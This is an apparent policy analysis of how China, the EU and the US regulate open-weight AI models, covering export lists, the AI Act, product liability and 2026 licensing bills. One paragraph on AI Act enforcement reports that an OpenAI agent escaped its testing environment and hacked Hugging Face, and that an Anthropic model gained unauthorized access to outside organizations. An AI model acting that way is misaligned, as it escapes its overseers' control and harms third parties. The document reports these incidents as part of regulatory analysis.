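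Chip controls are a limited response to dangerous weights. They affect only models that developers have yet to train, and they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. They also depend on American chips remaining necessary. An essay in Just Security questions whether the chokepoints that American policy has long relied on still exist. The short lag of the best Chinese models does not prove that the controls have failed, since the lag might have been even shorter without them.

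American companies also control access to the hosted models that Chinese developers may be distilling, and can close suspicious accounts and limit how many queries each customer sends. Export law adds less here than it does for chips. BIS has long held that using software remotely is not in itself an export, so putting a company on the Entity List does not clearly bar it from querying an American model. The House report also describes developers hiding behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which the list would not catch unless providers verified their customers' identities.

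American export law can do almost nothing to stop the initial release, because the developer is in China and published weights fall outside the EAR. The US government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files, but this would restrict publishing or importing them and raise the constitutional and statutory problems already described. Users could then turn to Chinese download sites. Another essay in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and recommends instead choosing how to release each model according to its risk, a choice that belongs to the developer or to a government with power over the developer.

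Some users still depend on American companies to run released weights for them. A rule for cloud providers could affect Airbnb's customer-service assistant, but it would be domestic regulation, and a user with enough hardware could avoid it.

Khawam's claim is therefore most convincing for the period before release, and chips are the strongest chokepoint. Chip controls are imprecise, though, because an exporter cannot know whether the model its customer trains next year will be dangerous or whether the customer will publish it, while the Chinese government is better placed to find out.

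### China's draft export list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require a licence to export the other 26 (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

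The draft would restrict the core technology of a large AI model that meets any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article whose title describes a Chinese "AI ban" shaking the world:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The first condition matches the threshold in the unenforced American control on closed weights. The third is relative, so an unchanged model could stop meeting it when stronger ones appear. Other entries depend on data or use. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on the most sensitive category of national data, and of AI technology for generating malicious code. It would restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

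In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry says that attackers could use some of the technology against critical infrastructure and that it might reach non-state groups. An American supporter of the hazardous-capability approach would recognize these reasons. Rong emphasizes a different concern, control over Chinese technology companies. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta, but Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The export list would give the authorities another way to stop such transfers.

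Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. Rong compares Kimi K3 with ERNIE 5.0, a closed model. Both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 would be affected, because Moonshot has published K3's weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but in the top ten. It would be exempt because its weights are also public.

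This resembles the American exclusion for published material, but the two treat first publication differently. An American developer generally needs no export licence to post its weights. Under the Chinese draft, the first open-source release of restricted technology would still count as an export, although the developer could use a simplified procedure. The ministry describes automatic licences that it would issue almost as soon as an exporter applies.

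| Act | US export rules | China's draft, for restricted technology |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |
| Publishing weights for the first time | No licence | Simplified, usually automatic licence |
| Installing a closed model abroad | Licence required above 10^26 operations, with exceptions, but not enforced | Licence required, automatic in some lower-risk cases |
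| Serving foreign users from a hosted model | No general licence requirement; the June order was an exception | No licence |

Like the notice that the United States once required for published encryption code, an automatic licence is not meant to delay a release. But officials could later start examining applications without a new law, so the draft would give Beijing a checkpoint at the stage where Washington has none. A prohibited technology could not be licensed at all, so much would depend on whether officials treated a general model that can write working exploits, such as GLM-5.3, as technology for generating malicious code. GLM-5.3 would presumably be exempt because it is already public, but a more capable successor might not be.

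Beijing has reason to use this power sparingly, since blocking prominent releases would work against the State Council's call, cited in the House report, for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. The simplified licences suggest that the ministries want open-weight models to remain available abroad but also want to be able to block individual releases. The draft doesn't cover use through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so a Canadian company could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet. The June order, by contrast, prevented Legion's Canadian developers from using Fable 5 this way.

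The public could comment on the draft until November 15. Meanwhile, the ministries introduced a temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant who said the requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. No final list appears to have been published by early December.

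## The European Union's rules for open models and defective software

American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models mostly bind American suppliers and users. The European Union instead places duties on any developer that makes a model available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts developers of open models from some of these duties, unless the model is among the most capable. A separate product liability law, which applies from December 9, 2026, lets people harmed by defective software claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

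### Which models are exempt

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission, the EU's executive, bases its enforcement of this part of the Act on them.

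The duties fall on the "provider", the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name. Uploading weights to a public download site counts as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free, and the provider is the developer, not the site. Zhipu AI would therefore be the provider of GLM-5.3 even though it is based in China. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly ruling out use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider.

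Providers of general-purpose models normally have five duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on training and testing for the authorities.
2. Give documentation to companies that build on the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption still needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. According to the Commission, these two requirements remain because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

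To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission interprets this as excluding models whose licences limit them to research, cap the number of users or require a separate licence for commercial use. Kimi K3 would probably fail because its licence requires some high-revenue companies to sign a separate agreement, while GLM-5.2's MIT licence would meet the licence requirement.

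A developer may still require credit, restrict dangerous uses in proportion to the risk, and verify who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly. Under American export law, by contrast, limiting who may download weights can weaken a developer's claim to the exclusion for published material.

A developer can keep the exemption if it gives away its weights and also sells optional services, such as a hosted version, but not if it offers the model only through its own paid platform.

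### When the exemption ends

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the unenforced American export rule. By the same approximation as before, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

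The European count of training compute includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data. It excludes the compute used to train a larger model whose answers the developer used for distillation, while the American rule could include it. A distilled model can therefore stay under the European threshold more easily, although the Commission could still designate it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must then do the following, whether or not the model is open, in addition to all the ordinary duties:

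- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Testing before release is the most important of these duties for an open-weight model. Developers notify regulators that a model is coming, but the Act does not require the Commission's approval, so a developer that has done its own assessment can publish without waiting for an answer.

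Developers can contest the presumption by showing that their model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission considers benchmark scores as well as compute, and the developer has the burden of proof. A developer whose open-weight model is several months behind the best closed models has an obvious argument. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so by 2028 a new model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability might escape the extra duties.

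The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce risk. This rule is appropriate for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards with further training.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

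If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other model.

| Original model | Modification | Limit | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 10^26 operations | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
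| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^23 operations | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes, with ordinary duties |

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

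The modifier does the same amount of work in the first and third rows but, oddly, takes on a full set of safety duties if the original developer kept its compute figure private and nobody can estimate it. Developers of open-weight models usually publish their architecture, so a modifier who also knows roughly how much training data they used can often estimate the figure.

A more serious weakness is that dangerous changes can require little training. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to restore filtered biology knowledge to their models, they used about 0.05 percent as much text as in the original training. An outsider who did this to a published model would fall far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines' broader standard, a significant change in systemic risk, might still cover the outsider, but the FAQ describes the threshold as if it were the whole rule.

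The original developer therefore remains mostly responsible for small changes, at least for a model with systemic risk. The Commission justified the one-third threshold partly by reasoning that developers cannot foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that they should plan for smaller ones. SB 1047's derivative rule divided responsibility similarly but used fixed amounts of compute and money.

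### What a recall could do

The European Commission has had four enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, request measures from the provider, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The current text of *Article 93*, which sets out the third power, allows the Commission to ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

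Officials can evaluate an open-weight model more easily than a closed one because they can download it without the developer's help. Chang (2026) reported in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU was already testing Chinese open-weight models in October. The harder part is responding if the tests reveal a danger.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but not for models themselves. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new users, and recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of a published model could comply with a withdrawal by deleting its own download page and asking other sites to remove their copies. It could attempt a recall by switching off its hosted version, warning known business customers and publishing a safer replacement. But it could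 not disable private copies, and the MIT licence gives it no practical way to make people stop using them.

A recall might still have some effect on businesses, which would not want to explain to customers or regulators why they kept using a recalled model, but it would have almost no effect on criminals. Because Article 93 is addressed to providers, it does not by itself require anyone who merely holds a copy to delete it.

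A fine gives the Commission more influence over a developer with European customers than over one that only posts files from abroad. The Act requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU, but a developer with no European revenue could ignore that requirement too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office had 36 people in the unit that evaluates models when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from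 the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that AI models could be recalled "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in a German article, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, that providers can also be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

The first dispute concerns closed models. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers argued that the Act does not cover such incidents because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research,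 development or prototyping before they reach the market.

That argument matters even more for open weights, which a regulator cannot contain after release. The guidelines support a broader reading, because they count a model's lifecycle from its main training run and call for risk assessment from then on. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might know about a model for months and have no power over it until the weights were public. A court may have to choose between the two readings.

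By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how the incidents had changed their safety practices. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter also asked for the capacity to check developers' own reports, including the compute figures that the presumption of systemic risk depends on. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model by early December.

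Developers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek R1-0528, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for such models. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

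### Software as a product

*Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the European Union's main new law on whom an injured person can sue, a question the AI Act does not address. The directive imposes strict liability on the makers of defective products, meaning they must pay for harm whether or not they were careless.

The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or the "mere source code" of a program. It does not mention weights, but they are probably software, because people run them rather than read them. That use makes strict liability in Europe more likely, and it also weakens a developer's claim to free-speech protection in the United States.

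Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they did not use professionally. A bank could not use the directive to recover its losses from a cyberattack, but a customer might be able to claim for family photographs that the attack destroyed.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning after sale, and any official recall. A Commission recall could therefore help an injured person in court even if it retrieved no copies of the model.

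The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
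- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

The claimant's expert can test an open-weight model without waiting for the developer to disclose anything, but this helps only if someone has kept the version that caused the harm.

The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore does not cover the November 4 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would cover a product built on that model and launched in 2027. Member states must also write the directive into national law by December 9. If a country is late, people there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Their courts would apply existing national law, interpreting it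 to fit the directive as far as possible.

### Free weights from a company that sells hosting

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption clearly covers a student who posts a model for others to study, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers.

Suppose a Paris company publishes a model's weights under the MIT licence and earns its money by hosting the same model. A man in Lyon asks the model whether two medicines are safe to take together, follows its wrong answer and is poisoned. If he paid for the hosted version, the company supplied it commercially and cannot use the open-source exclusion. The company could still argue that the bad advice is information, not a defective product, citing *Krone* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a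 newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. The man would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. No ruling has yet settled whether that distinction holds for a language model.

If he had downloaded the free weights, the company could also rely on the open-source exclusion. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the company some support. They treat posting free software on an open repository as non-commercial unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The Paris company showed neither of the two clear signs of commercial activity that the recitals name, which are charging a price and taking personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

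The man's best answer comes from the AI Act, which also defines placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether free or paid. The Commission's guidelines list a free upload as an example. A company that accepts that it is a provider under the Act will find it awkward to argue that the same upload was not commercial under the directive. But the guidelines expressly exclude liability law, and the directive has its own wording on open source.

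The man seems to have the slightly better argument when a company plainly uses free weights to sell its hosting. Until a court decides, a business that publishes weights cannot be sure that a zero price protects it. Moonshot could be even less sure, because Kimi K3's licence restricts some commercial users and so may not count as free and open-source.

### A business that builds on open weights

Liability is clearer for a company that puts the weights into its own product. Suppose a Belgian company builds the Paris model into an app that reminds people to take their medicines, and the app tells a customer to take a double dose. As the app's manufacturer, the Belgian company is liable for every component, including a model it downloaded for free.

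If the Paris company supplied the weights outside a commercial activity, only the Belgian company pays. If the release was commercial and the model itself was defective, the customer can claim the full amount from either company. The Paris company is not liable, however, if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights, for instance because the Belgian company's fine-tuning introduced it.

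A licence cannot limit what the injured customer may claim, but it can affect how the two companies share the cost. The MIT licence disclaims all liability, so the Belgian company might have trouble recovering anything from the Paris company. A business that uses free weights may therefore take on most of the legal risk.

The directive is much harder to apply to criminal misuse. If an attacker removes a model's safeguards and uses it to destroy someone's photographs, the developer can argue that the model was safe when released and that the attacker turned it into a different product. The victim could answer that safeguards anyone can remove were the defect. The victim would need evidence of what a person is entitled to expect from open weights, and would first have to find out which model the attacker had used.

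### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, where the injured person must show that someone was careless. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Unlike product liability, it could have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, and harm that was purely financial or came from discrimination.

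The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and formally withdrew it later that year. Industry groups had argued that it duplicated the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave companies and victims with legal uncertainty. The announcement came during a wider push to reduce regulation and on the same day that Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules in Paris. Some critics therefore suspected American pressure, which the Commission denied.

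Claims that fall outside the Product Liability Directive depend on the ordinary negligence law of each of the EU's 27 countries. A Dutch hospital and a Polish bank hit by attackers using the same open-weight model would have to prove fault and causation under different national rules, without special EU rules to help them get evidence from the developer.

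## The US certification and licensing bills of 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess them before release, but does not require them to get approval. In the second half of 2026, the US Congress considered whether to require it. By December 4 it had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which has become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

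### Licensing proposals since 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also proposed outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. He did not want the rules to burden start-ups and open-source projects below the threshold.

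That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller argument. It said that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models can spread quickly through open release or theft. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. It discussed licensing as one option for enforcement, noting that governments already license activities in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

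Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a short framework in September. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators had written to Meta in June about the leak of its LLaMA weights, but their framework did not address what a licence could do once weights had spread.

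The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the same Congress, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It lapsed when that Congress ended, but the bills of December 2026 also put their regulator in the Commerce Department.

### How aviation and drug approval work

A company that designs an airliner must use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets published standards. For example, the wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. If the design meets the standards, the FAA certifies it. The factory needs a separate approval, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can fly. Anyone who later makes a major change to the design, even a different company, needs a certificate for that change.

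If the FAA finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft it has already approved, it can order American operators to repair or ground the aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months.

Drug approval depends less on fixed numbers. A company usually tests a new drug in three phases of human trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug if substantial evidence shows that it works and its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. The approval covers a particular formula made in a particular way. If patients are later harmed, the FDA can withdraw approval, and the company can ask pharmacies to return their stock.

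Both systems assume that the regulator knows what to test for, that the product will stay much as it was when tested, and that someone can withdraw it if the tests missed something. AI models fit the first assumption poorly, whether or not their weights are public, because no test of a model is as settled as the test of an aircraft wing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, found that the framework's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, relied on methods and deliverables that "do not yet exist".

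The other two assumptions hold reasonably well for a hosted model, because the provider controls every change and can switch the model off. They fail for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can alter them after approval and nobody can recall the copies. An aviation-style certificate for weights would therefore have to be right the first time and cover versions that did not exist when the certifier tested the model.

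### From voluntary testing to approval in practice

The federal government began with voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. President Trump set them up on June 2, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14409, the news syndicator ArcaMax reported that week. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent the letter that took two Claude models offline. This gave developers reason to doubt how voluntary the reviews were, particularly after the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded companies in July of the "tools at our disposal". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It describes MONITOR's approval requirement as "in effect formalizing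 the Trump administration's current approach".

This informal system gives the government more power over hosted models than over open ones. A company that hosts its model depends on the government's goodwill for as long as it sells access, while one that publishes weights depends on it only until they are released. Officials could still make trouble for that company's next model. The government has even less power over foreign developers. The American and British testing institutes examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published its weights, but neither could have stopped the release if the results had been worse.

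An informal system is also hard on developers, because it has no published standard for models to meet and no way for companies to appeal. Both supporters and critics of strict regulation therefore had reasons to want a statute.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

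On July 23 they introduced the part of the draft that dealt with advanced models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page. The bill has three levels of duty:

- A *frontier developer* is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report, including any risk assessments, no later than the moment it deploys a model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
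- A *large frontier developer* has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an auditor every year to check that it is following the framework.
- A *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private auditor that judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

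The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times more efficient, a developer could build a model as dangerous as today's largest with a tenth of the computing power and have no duties under the bill.

Like SB 53, the bill counts publishing weights as deployment. It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already hosted a model would therefore have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer's model after such a change. But the company would not need anyone's permission to release the weights.

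The verification organization judges whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's test more than the FAA's. The FDA can count how many patients in a trial recovered and how many had side effects, but a verifier would have to weigh thousands of small benefits against the chance of one attack that may never happen. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree as a result.

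A developer could also reject the verifier's advice. It would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the Commerce Department. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that refuse to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but lists no penalty for declining to make the recommended changes.

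### The power to stop a model

The bill's main power to block a release is in its section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophe, as in SB 53, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

An order would go through these stages:

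1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
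3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Each renewal needs new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

The government could keep a model's weights private for 135 days without a renewal. For the first 45 days, no court could hear an ordinary challenge, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

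The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or "channels of access", so the government could forbid a company to publish a model's weights but let it keep hosting the model. Such an order would be more proportionate than the June order against Anthropic.

The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors may have meant to prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received. But the Commerce Department based that letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limit did not apply.

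In ordinary language, an imminent catastrophe is about to happen, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already only a chance of harm. On this reading, the government would not have to show that anyone was planning an attack, because a published model that could help destroy a power grid would create a present risk as soon as people could download it. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

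The definition has another ambiguity that matters for open weights. It covers help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help with building exploits is publicly available because anyone can download GLM-5.3. If that argument succeeded, each dangerous open release would make the next one easier to defend. Another clause supports the opposite reading. Like SB 53, it does not let a developer excuse a risk by pointing to information from another AI model.

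### Anthropic's draft and the bills of December

By autumn, other lawmakers were working on stronger powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, created a power to block unsafe models, and overridden state laws.

Anthropic's proposal leaked on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have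 to persuade a federal court to issue the order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had tested the model.

The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. Hashim thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law, but praised its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

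Anthropic had seen the government shut off two of its models with a private letter, so it had a reason to want a judge involved. A court hearing before any restraint would also answer much of the free-speech objection to licensing. But a hearing takes time, and delay matters much more for weights than for a hosted model.

The three proposals that followed took the opposite approach. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan revised FRONTIER, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

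| Proposal | Who tests | Approval before release | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed verification organizations, for very large developers | No | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER, revised | Verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | The federal government |
| MONITOR | Verification organizations | Yes | The federal government, by withholding approval |
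| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the December proposals. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the government could limit how quickly a company's models became more capable. SAFE would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people.

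SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not take effect for 18 months. The UK's AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap held, then about a year before the testing rules began, open-weight models would already match the closed models that existed when the law passed.

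The July bill and Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer could therefore satisfy the federal rules for publishing weights and still have to meet stricter ones in California.

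### Who licenses and pays the verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted the idea of independent verification organizations, takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies, but the verifiers would need paying clients.

Under the July bill, a would-be verifier would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new models. A new official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the applicant only if its plan was adequate and it had shown that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make,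 which gives it a strong reason to record its concerns in writing.

The developer would choose its own verifier and could replace it if it disliked the reports. If five companies met the "very large" threshold, a verifier that lost one client would lose a fifth of its possible market. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of the annual compliance audits, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department.

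Anthropic's draft has weaker protections. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, and evaluators would register but would not need a licence. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

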